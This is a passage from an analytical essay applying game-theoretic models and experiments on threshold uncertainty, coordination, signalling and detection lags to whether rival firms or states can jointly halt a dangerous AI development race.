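| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe. When the range was ten chips wider, no group escaped. This matches the theory, which predicts the change between widths of 10 and 20 chips.

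However, the line of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes in this game. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, complete safety would be an equilibrium even for the range from 100 to 200. Anyone applying the result elsewhere has to compare the loss with the cost of restraint, as well as ask how well the threshold is known.

### Warnings that come halfway

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as they get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such news would help, using a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Players saw one another's payments after every round.

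Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided disaster 90 per cent of the time. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster on average. Other groups began with that wide range and received a surprise warning after five rounds. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, leaving the chance at 38 per cent. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132, a tenth of its original width, raised the chance to 61 per cent.

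Payments in the second half of the game were clearly higher after the narrow warning than with no warning. But there were only ten groups of each kind, and the rise from 42 to 61 per cent was not statistically significant. An average payment of $22 per player would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning paid that much.

The next experiment gave some players news that was worse as well as more precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups for each version of the game. Some groups first heard that they would need between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that they would need between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155, depending on the version.

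Both warnings raised contributions, but neither made a significant difference to success. After the broader warning, 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens, and after the narrower one, 36 per cent did, compared with 28 per cent of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. The warnings may have come too late, since a group that had aimed for about 100 tokens had only five rounds left to catch up.

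Knowing the threshold did not guarantee success either. All the groups that knew they needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64 per cent did when they knew they needed 150, three quarters of everything they had. A precise warning seemed to help in the first experiment, but narrowing the threshold's range just as sharply in the second left most groups short. A race that has already gone a long way may resemble the second experiment, where the threshold is well located but stopping requires a very large sacrifice.

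### From ten players to two

A race between two companies or two states differs from these games in ways that mostly favour restraint. A unit of restraint is worth ten times as much to a group of ten players as to the player who exercises it, but only twice as much to a group of two, so with two players there are fewer cases in which both want mutual restraint but neither will hold back. Barrett also finds that a treaty among two or three countries can achieve full cooperation even when the catastrophe alone would not deter cheating, because if one country left, the others would reduce their own efforts too. But he assumes that countries comply with treaties they join, which rivals in a race may doubt.

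In Barrett's model, the danger depends on the sum of what everyone does, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone. A single firm that restarts therefore brings on all of the added danger in their model.

Two firms in a hypothetical race have stopped side by side, and the cliff ahead is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps. Falling off would mean a loss of 11 for each of them, so the first step has an expected loss of 0.11. If being one step ahead is worth 0.2, a firm will take that step even though its rival has stopped. The rival then catches up, and both face the same temptation again. After 30 steps the firms are level, having run a 30 per cent risk of ruin for nothing. If they had known the cliff was at step 30, both would have had good reason to stop at step 29.

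It can help if the firms watch each other. If the rival sees the first step and matches it at once, the lead is worth almost nothing but the step still brings a loss of 0.11, so neither firm takes it. A quick response can therefore partly substitute for the known threshold in Barrett's model.

The experiments don't show how well this works. Uncertainty did less harm to players in the ten-round game, who could watch each other, than to the students who chose only once. But the possible thresholds in that game started at $0, so any payment improved the chance of escape. The average total of $101 gave a 42 per cent chance, however the players arrived at it. None of these experiments used two players or offered a prize for getting ahead.

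Rivals can also agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Such a limit gives everyone an obvious place to stop, as 15 chips each did for the students. But going slightly over it is not disastrous in itself, so the other players have to impose the penalty. Barrett recommends penalties that work wherever the threshold lies, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

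Uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. It makes each step in the race look less valuable, whereas uncertainty about the threshold makes a pause harder because each step looks less dangerous. People who say that "uncertainty" favours racing or stopping need to say which kind they mean.

There may also be no threshold. If both players put the chance of that at one half, their expected loss from continuing the race is half what it would be if they were sure the threshold existed, but they can still agree to stop if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Agreement is harder if one player thinks the threshold probably exists and the other thinks it doesn't.

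### Whether the players see the same danger in AI

In the previous section's main example, a player would keep to a joint halt if racing alone carried a risk of at least 15.4 per cent. Suppose one side estimates that risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The second side expects 2.35 from racing alone and only 1 from a joint halt, so it races and the joint halt fails, even if its estimate is wrong. The first side may then race too, for fear of being left behind.

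The heads of several leading AI companies say that the danger is serious. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed, according to Superville and Tang's 2026 Associated Press report, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The chip experiments are a reason for some caution about these statements, because students with an uncertain threshold also called for more restraint than the others did, and then gave about half as much.

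President Trump responded the next day, on a visit to Ireland. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said they concerned "things that won't happen". He also said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, he rated the danger as low and the prize as high, and each of these judgments makes a joint halt harder to sustain.

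On 14 September, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He compared it to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. Ten days later, before a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

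By November Trump's tone had changed. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Someone who expects to manage a risk accepts that it is real, but may still put it well below the level at which stopping is worthwhile. A country can also adopt guardrails and continue to race.

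It is harder to tell what China's leaders believe. In September Trump said that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also", but that was only his description. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) had contrasted his dismissal of the danger with concern in both Europe and China. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That statement publicly acknowledges that control could fail, but it doesn't show how likely Chinese leaders think that is or what they would give up to prevent it. Chinese companies are still building AI. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence along with more than $53 billion of investment.

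Experts also disagree with one another. Roussel and colleagues put the typical median forecast of human extinction from AI at about 5 per cent. Researchers give higher figures when a survey also counts outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Even if a lone race accounted for the whole 5 per cent, that risk would support a joint halt in the example above only if C rose from 10 to at least 37, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two governments could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the catastrophe would be that bad.

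The American public is more worried about AI than President Trump's remarks in September suggest. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite such polls as further evidence that states are becoming more worried. But the polls don't measure what people would give up, and they cover only one of the two leading countries. A president can also depart far from public opinion, as Trump's remarks show.

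Trump and the executives might agree on a joint halt more easily than on the danger. His stated condition in November was about America's position relative to China, and a halt that both countries kept would preserve any lead the United States already had. That might appeal to a president who doubts the danger but wants to stay ahead. For the same reason, China would have to fear the race more, or expect something in return, before agreeing to stop while behind.

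## Why players who prefer a joint halt may still race

Two players can agree that a race is too dangerous and still race. The stag hunt worked out earlier assumes a 20 per cent risk in a lone race and 22 per cent in a joint one. Each player gets 1 from a joint halt, 0.4 from racing while the other halts, −1.03 from a joint race and −2 from halting while the other races. Both would much rather halt together, but each has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

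Suppose a player thinks the rival will halt with probability q. Halting is then worth q − 2(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 0.4q − 1.03(1 − q). Halting is better when

q ≥ 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.6),

which is about 62 per cent. Here 0.97 is what a player loses by halting against a rival who races, and 0.6 is what a player loses by racing against a rival who halts. Someone who thinks the rival's choice is a coin toss should race.

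Game theorists call a choice risk dominant in a symmetric game like this one if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to do either thing, as an MIT lecture explains. Racing is risk dominant here, even though the joint halt is better for both players. Small changes in the example can alter how much confidence a player needs:

| Change to the example | Confidence needed to halt |
| --- | --- |
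| None | 62% |
| A safe defeat is worth −1 instead of 0 | 70% |
| A safe defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 56% |
| A joint race carries a 30% risk instead of 22% | 8% |
| The risk is 90% whether one player races or both | 1.5% |

The payoff for losing made no difference to whether a joint halt was an equilibrium, but it affects whether the players dare to choose it. The last row is the case in which neither player had a reason to stop first, however terrible the race. That holds only if a player is certain that the rival will race. If there is even a 2 per cent chance that the rival will halt, the player does better to stop.

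### Security for one side, danger for the other

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the stag hunt to explain why states content with what they have may still arm against each other. Each would like everyone to disarm but may worry that another state has misunderstood the situation, cannot control its impulses or distrusts some third party. Voicing these suspicions gives the others more reason to doubt it too.

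States also face a problem that hunters do not. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough for that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack. (Jervis thinks the British were half right, since the German fleet was indeed aimed at them.)

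States can also overlook the joint halt. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Jervis argues that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Opponents and supporters could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about what to do.

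Jervis argues that cooperation is easiest when being cheated does little harm but a complete breakdown of cooperation does a lot. In the table above, a milder defeat and a more dangerous joint race each reduce the confidence a player needs in the other before halting. People who tell a government that second place in AI would mean permanent subjugation therefore make a halt harder to reach, whether or not they are right.

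### Fear of the other side's fear

A player may also worry that the rival is worried. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational sides attacked, although neither wanted a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think this.

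In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being attacked by surprise is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Both sides know the chance that each will attack when it should not, perhaps by mistake or because of a hidden preference for war. If each chance is 20 per cent, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. If either chance rises above 50 per cent, both sides choose to attack.

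In this model, either one side's chance of attacking is high enough on its own to justify a first strike by the other, or it isn't and everyone can see that, so the fears do not build up gradually.

Schelling did find a gradual spiral of fear when he added imperfect warning systems. A government that grows more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence that one has begun. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Schelling concluded that a country might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Rivals in a joint halt would have a similar problem if each planned to resume work on any sign that the other had restarted.

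### How a small doubt can spread

In Schelling's first model, neither side knows anything that the other does not. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study what happens when each side has private information about its own preferences. In their model, each of two leaders decides whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, which may be psychological as well as monetary. Only the leader who bears it knows how large it is, although both leaders know how likely each possible cost is. A leader who builds alone gains μ, and a leader who holds back while the other builds loses d. If p is the chance that the rival builds, a leader will build when the cost is no more than

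(1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, with μ = 1 and d = 12. A leader whose cost is below 1 will build whatever the rival does, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is such a leader. That chance makes building worthwhile for any leader whose cost is below 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.1. The chance that the rival builds is therefore at least 21 per cent, which raises the threshold to 3.31. Repeating the calculation raises the chance to 33, 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100 per cent, so every leader builds.

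Yet if the leaders could see each other's costs, there would be an 81 per cent chance that each was willing to hold back if the other did. Reducing the temptation does not help much. If μ is 0.1, only 1 per cent of leaders want to build regardless, but the doubt still spreads to everyone, in 18 steps instead of eight.

Whether the doubt spreads this far depends on how common the nearly aggressive leaders are. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race is the only equilibrium if, for every cost c, the share of leaders with costs below c is at least c/d. Suppose instead that only 5 per cent of leaders have costs below 5, spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the rest between 5 and 10. With μ = 1, the share who build rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent and stops there. There is then an equilibrium in which almost no one builds, although everyone building is still an equilibrium too.

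In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders race even though they understand everything except each other's preferences. Jervis had argued that such arms races continue partly because leaders do not understand them. The model's explanation seems more worrying, because teaching leaders how the race works would not make them stop.

However, the spiral occurs only if each side is unsure of the other's cost. In the version with costs spread evenly and μ = 0.1, suppose everyone learns one leader's cost. If it is above about 0.22, as it will be 98 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which that leader holds back and the rival does too, unless the rival's own cost is below 0.1. A player who can make its own preferences clear may therefore be able to end the spiral without learning its rival's.

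Fear can also make a player give way. In a later bargaining model, from *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to give way, as in the game of chicken.

### Small errors about the danger

The leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model differ for their own reasons, such as domestic politics. Rivals may also be unsure about something that affects them both, such as how dangerous the technology is. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys global games, which are models where each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of the true situation.

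In a simple example adapted from the MIT lecture, racing is worth 0. Halting is worth θ if the rival halts and θ − 1 if the rival races, so θ measures how attractive a joint halt is. If both players know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, they are in a stag hunt. If θ is above 1, halting is better whatever the rival does, and if θ is below 0, racing is always better.

Suppose that each player estimates θ with a small error and knows that the rival does the same. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. A rival with an estimate below 0 will certainly race, so the chance that the rival races is at least about one half. Halting is then worth roughly −0.5 at best, so the player races. A player with a slightly higher estimate knows this and also races, and the same step repeats for higher estimates. Similar reasoning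 works downwards from 1, where players halt because they expect a rival with a higher estimate to halt.

The two chains meet at 0.5. A player with exactly that estimate thinks the rival is equally likely to halt or race, so halting is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as racing. Players with higher estimates halt, and those with lower estimates race. If the true value is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both players race even though they can be sure that a joint halt would be better for them and could be an equilibrium.

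More accurate estimates do not solve this problem, because a player at the dividing line never knows whether the rival's estimate is higher or lower. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players have to make the risk-dominant choice as the errors in their estimates shrink towards zero.

In the running example, two players who see a 20 per cent risk in a lone race will therefore halt only if they put the risk of a joint race above about 25 per cent, so at 22 per cent they race. The result assumes that the risks could have been low enough to make racing dominant or high enough to make halting dominant. It also assumes that the players follow a long chain of reasoning about each other, which few real leaders would do.

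If both players learned θ from the same public source, neither would have to wonder what the other had seen, and the joint halt would again be an equilibrium at 0.4. Rivals therefore have a reason to measure the danger together, even if each already has good private estimates.

### Talk and costly concessions

Two players who both prefer a joint halt may not be able to arrange one just by saying so. Baliga and Sjöström note that the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is especially difficult in a stag hunt like this one. A player who plans to race also wants the rival to halt, since racing alone is worth 0.4 and a joint race −1.03. Players would therefore promise to halt whether or not they meant it, and the rival would learn nothing from the promise.

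Baliga and Sjöström found that leaders can avoid this by exchanging messages before they choose. In their model, each leader can send a conciliatory message ("Dove") or an aggressive one ("Hawk"). The messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In the equilibrium they construct, leaders who are very reluctant to build say Dove and mean it. The most aggressive leaders also say Dove, because they want the rival to disarm while they build. Leaders in between say Hawk.

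If both leaders say Hawk, neither builds, and if one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. Saying Hawk therefore causes more arms races, but it removes any doubt about what the rival will do. The leaders in between say Hawk anyway because they care most about matching the rival's choice. Once they have identified themselves this way, two leaders who both say Dove can trust each other more, because only the rare, very aggressive leaders are still pretending to be peaceful.

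Without talk, the example with μ = 0.1 always ended in an arms race. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the same example with talk gives these results:

| Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 63% |
| One builds alone | 24% |
| Both build | 12% |

That is a large improvement. They prove that the chance of an arms race can be brought close to zero, but only if leaders who would build regardless are rare enough. In this example, raising the chance of joint restraint to 95 per cent requires that only one leader in 10,000 be of this kind, instead of one in 100. There is also always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

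History has examples of both sincere and insincere doves. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building warships. Baliga and Sjöström treat this as a sincere offer, to which Germany gave a hawkish reply. In 1935 Hitler's government signed an accord limiting its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, which he had no intention of respecting. The British knew that his strength was hard to judge, but decided that trusting him was worth the risk.

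A player can be more convincing by giving something up. The political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes "greedy" states, which want war, from "security seekers", which want peace. In his 1997 model, a state's early decisions about armaments can show its rival which kind it is. Kydd also argues that a trustworthy state can reassure its rival by making a first concession so large that an untrustworthy state would not make it.

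The earlier payoffs show how large such a concession has to be. Suppose a trustworthy player sees a 20 per cent risk in a lone race and 30 per cent in a joint one. Moving from a joint race to a joint halt would raise its payoff from −1.95 to 1, a gain of 2.95. An untrustworthy player sees risks of only 10 and 15 per cent and would race even if the rival halted. Tricking the rival into halting would raise its payoff from −0.225 to 1.7, a gain of 1.925. If a concession that lowers a player's payoff by 2.5 would convince the rival, only the trustworthy player would gain by making it. A concession that lowers it by 1 would not show whether the player is trustworthy, since both types would make it.

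In this example, the honest player has to give up most of what the halt is worth. It can give up much less if the concession would hurt a cheat more. For example, a company that means to stop loses little by giving up equipment that is useful only for a restart, but a company that plans to restart loses its chance to get ahead.

### Why two players find it easier than many

Adding players makes a stag hunt harder. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, describe a version for any number of players, in which the safe choice has a fixed payoff and the payoff of the risky choice rises as more people choose it. In the minimum-effort game, the result depends entirely on the player who makes the least effort, much as a single company that keeps racing can endanger everyone.

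*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this game. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

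Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best when they all choose 7. In seven groups of 14 to 16 people, about a third of the players chose 7 in the first round and hardly anyone chose 1. But players who chose high numbers lost money and switched to lower ones. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round most players chose 1.

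Pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 ending up at 7 when the same two people played each other repeatedly. Group size alone does not explain this, since pairs whose members changed partners every round did not reliably settle at 7. With a fixed partner, a player can choose a high number for a few rounds and give the other person time to respond.

Choosing a higher number is also easier to justify in a pair than in a large group. Going up by one number costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if everyone else has gone at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 50 per cent. In a pair, a player need only think the other more likely than not to go that high, but in a group of 16, even if each of the other 15 independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that they all will is only 46 per cent.

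Communication can greatly change the results of these experiments, as the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1992 with a two-player stag hunt. Without messages, almost all pairs settled on the safe but worse outcome. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, about half the pairs reached the better outcome, and when both could, nearly all did. Players in that game had no reason to make a false promise, because a player who made the safe choice earned the same whatever the partner did. A company that intends to race, however, gains a great deal if its rival believes it will stop.

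A large group may also do better if it starts small. In experiments that the economist Roberto Weber published in 2006, groups that were large from the start failed to coordinate on high numbers. But some groups that started as pairs and grew slowly kept their numbers high, as long as newcomers knew how the group had played before. For AI, this suggests starting with an agreement between the two leading states and admitting others later, though that would work only if the states left out could not soon catch up.

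## Who stops first and how soon the rival finds out

The players in the stag hunts above choose without seeing each other's choice. In a race that lasts for years, one player can stop while the other watches, which makes it much easier for both to stop. In the running example, a player who stops in plain view gets 1, because the rival sees this and does best to stop too. A player who races gets −1.03, because the rival races as well. Neither player has to fear stopping alone, so the one who moves first stops.

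In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far this reasoning holds when the danger grows over time. They then ask what happens if one side learns late that the other has stopped, or if the rival may never stop.

### The model

Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, which Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding its teams and infrastructure. It still earns money from its existing technology, but less if its rival continues to advance.

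The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. While either firm is advancing, both face a hazard that depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology. The hazard disappears once both have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' income. Both firms know the hazard at every level of technology, though they need not know where any threshold lies.

In the simplest example, a firm's yearly income is

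e^(α × own progress − β × rival's progress),

with progress measured in years of development. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a firm's income grows at a rate of 50 per cent a year if it advances alone and 25 per cent a year if both advance. If it stands still while the rival advances, its income shrinks at 25 per cent a year.

### Why visible stops end the race

Suppose firm B has stopped and firm A is deciding whether to continue. Each further year of progress raises all of A's future income at the rate α but also exposes all of it to the hazard, λ. A therefore continues while α is greater than λ and stops once λ reaches α. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of income.

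Assuming the rival's technology stands still, the ceiling is the first date at which the proportional gain from advancing no longer exceeds the hazard. If the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, it reaches 0.5 after ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6 years.

Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction (working back from the last decision) that no equilibrium goes past the ceiling if each firm sees at once when the other stops. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has already stopped will stop too. So if both are still racing, A can end the danger by stopping, because B will see it and stop immediately. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, and even then the extra income is not worth the risk, so neither firm goes on.

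The proof also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and face the same choice with one fewer racer. Large groups did badly in the minimum-effort experiments, but those players chose simultaneously in each round. But the chain of reasoning gets longer with more firms, and every firm has to trust all the others to follow it.

### Further than both firms would like

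When each firm can see the other stop, the race ends, but later than even the firms would like. While both advance, each one's progress reduces the other's income, so their incomes grow at only α − β. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the hazard reaches 0.25, which in the example takes about 0.9 years. The chance of a disaster by then would be 14 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at the ceiling.

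Measured from the earlier date, going on to the ceiling costs each firm about 7 per cent of the value of its future income. Yet neither will stop at 0.9 years, because at that point a firm gains by continuing whether or not its rival stops. The ceiling is the point where their prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. (The earlier date is the best one for the two firms only. A disaster that also harmed other people would justify stopping sooner.)

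Fiercer competition raises the ceiling. In another example, the firms divide a market, and Fudenberg and Koh vary how strongly each firm's share depends on being ahead. With one set of their numbers, the ceiling is about 1.0 if the market is always split evenly and 3.5 if relative progress matters. In the second case, no equilibrium ends before a floor of about 1.9, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

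When a small lead is worth a great deal, the weaker firm may stop well before the ceiling. A leader whose rival is far behind has less to gain from further progress, so it also stops before the ceiling. The danger therefore ends sooner when the weaker firm drops out early.

### When news travels slowly

The proof fails if the rival doesn't see a stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives at random at rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. The news shows that a firm has stopped but not when. Until the news arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

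To isolate the effect of the lag, take a race that has already reached the ceiling, with a constant hazard of λ = 1 a year. That is an extreme danger, since a race has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting another year without disaster. Keep α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and let the discount rate r be 0.1. A firm that knew its rival had stopped would now stop at once. As multiples of a firm's current yearly income, the possible outcomes are worth:

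- Both stop now: 1/r, or 10
- Both race for ever: 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18
- Stop first, while the rival races until the news arrives: (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

After one firm stops, its income shrinks at the rate β and the hazard continues until its rival notices. The rival then stops too, and whatever income is left becomes safe.

Stopping first is worth as much as racing for ever when

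(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω.

Multiplying out the left-hand side and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves (ω/r)(λ − α + β) = α, so the minimum detection rate is

ω = rα / (λ − α + β).

With these numbers it is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 years. (Fudenberg and Koh also require r to be greater than α − β, which their own numbers do not satisfy, but the payoffs are finite without that condition.)

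| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of racing for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 5 years | 1.94 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| 5 weeks | 8.90 | 1.18 |
| None | 10 | 1.18 |

If the average lag is longer than 15 years, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes the disaster certain. There are also equilibria in which the firms stop together. If the lag is shorter, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time.

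The average lag can be as long as 15 years only because the race is so dangerous. With that lag, the news has just a one in 16 chance of reaching the rival before the disaster, but a firm will still stop first because it expects so little from racing. The news would have to arrive within six years on average if the hazard were 0.55 a year instead of 1, or within five if the hazard were 1 but the discount rate were 0.3.

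Stopping first is easier when β is higher, that is, when the rival's progress hurts a firm more. If it hurts twice as much (β = 0.5), the longest workable lag before the rival finds out rises from 15 to 20 years. The firm that stops first does suffer more from falling behind, but only until the rival finds out, whereas two firms that never stop racing hurt each other for as long as they survive.

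### The advantage of stopping second

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would rather the other stopped first. Suppose A has stopped and B keeps racing until it finds out, which takes one year on average. B's position is then worth (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ − α + ω), or 6.88, compared with 4.68 for A. B's is worth more because B gains ground on A before stopping and runs no risk of stopping alone.

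The firms are therefore in a war of attrition, in which both suffer while they hold out and each hopes the other will give in. The contest is limited because delay harms each firm far more than stopping second benefits it. With an average lag of five weeks, the firm that stops second is only 0.63 better off than the one that stops first. Each year of racing together lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, at least at first, so a month of waiting cancels the gain.

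Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the race's expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the lag. This bound is fairly loose. In this example, with an average lag of less than four days, it limits the expected overshoot to about nine weeks, which at a hazard of 1 a year means up to a 16 per cent chance of disaster.

### A rival that may never stop

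So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop after hearing that the firm had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy type" of rival, which never stops. Stopping against such a rival leads to an outcome worth 0.74 to the firm that stops, less than the 1.18 from racing.

To end the race, one of two willing firms can now stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on a date they expect each other to keep. Stopping together brings a willing pair the full 10, but the date creates a new temptation to keep racing past it until there is proof that the rival stopped. A firm that waits for proof loses a little if the rival is willing, but avoids stopping alone if the rival is crazy.

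Which of these can work depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing. With an average lag of about three years and four months (a detection rate of 0.3), there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Below 7% | Every equilibrium is a race to ruin |
| 7% to 26% | Willing firms may stop together or race for ever, but neither will stop first |
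| Above 26% | Racing for ever is no longer a certainty in any equilibrium |

The middle zone resembles Hassabis's position at Davos, in favour of a joint pause but not a lone one.

In the top zone, two willing firms can still fail to stop, because each may hold out hoping the other will go first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of this is at most the square of the ratio of the boundary odds to the actual odds, where the odds are the chance that the rival is willing divided by the chance that it is not. At a detection rate of 0.3, the boundary odds are 0.35. If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be willing as not, the actual odds are 1 and the limit is about 12 per cent. If each is 75 per cent confident that the other is willing, the odds are 3 and the limit is about 1.4 per cent.

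### How faster detection can destroy a halt

Faster detection doesn't necessarily help. A firm that stops first benefits because its rival responds sooner, but a firm that waits for proof also benefits, because the proof comes sooner and the firm spends less time racing unnecessarily.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 that the rival is willing, or about an 8 per cent chance. The table shows what a willing firm can expect at three detection rates. "Wait for proof" assumes that a willing rival has stopped on the agreed date.

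| Choice | Rate 0.3 (lag 3.3 years) | Rate 1 (lag 1 year) | Rate 2 (lag 6 months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop together | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

At a rate of 0.3, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so the joint halt is an equilibrium. Once the rate passes about 0.43, waiting is better, so each firm would break an agreement to stop on the same day, and each knows that the other would too. Stopping first remains worse than racing until the rate passes about 1.79. Between those two thresholds, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium, even though they have better information than at the lower rates where a joint halt is possible.

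When the rate is above 1.79, there is an equilibrium in which one willing firm stops and the other follows when it hears the news, but success is still far from certain. At a rate of 2, the limit on the chance that two willing firms race for ever is 90 per cent, and even with instant news it is 30 per cent.

A willing firm in this example has little hope anyway, since its rival is 92 per cent likely never to stop. The same formulas give more useful results for a milder race. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 a year, α is 0.15, β is 0.1 and r is still 0.1, and each firm thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to be willing. The two can stop together if the average lag is longer than about 5.5 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if the lag is shorter than about 3.8 years. If the lag is between those values, the firms race until catastrophe in every equilibrium.

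In this milder race, the harmful range is narrow and includes only very long lags. Cutting the lag from four years to one month would help rivals a great deal, because the limit on the chance that two willing firms never stop would fall to 7 per cent. A modest cut could do harm by making waiting attractive without making it safe to stop first.

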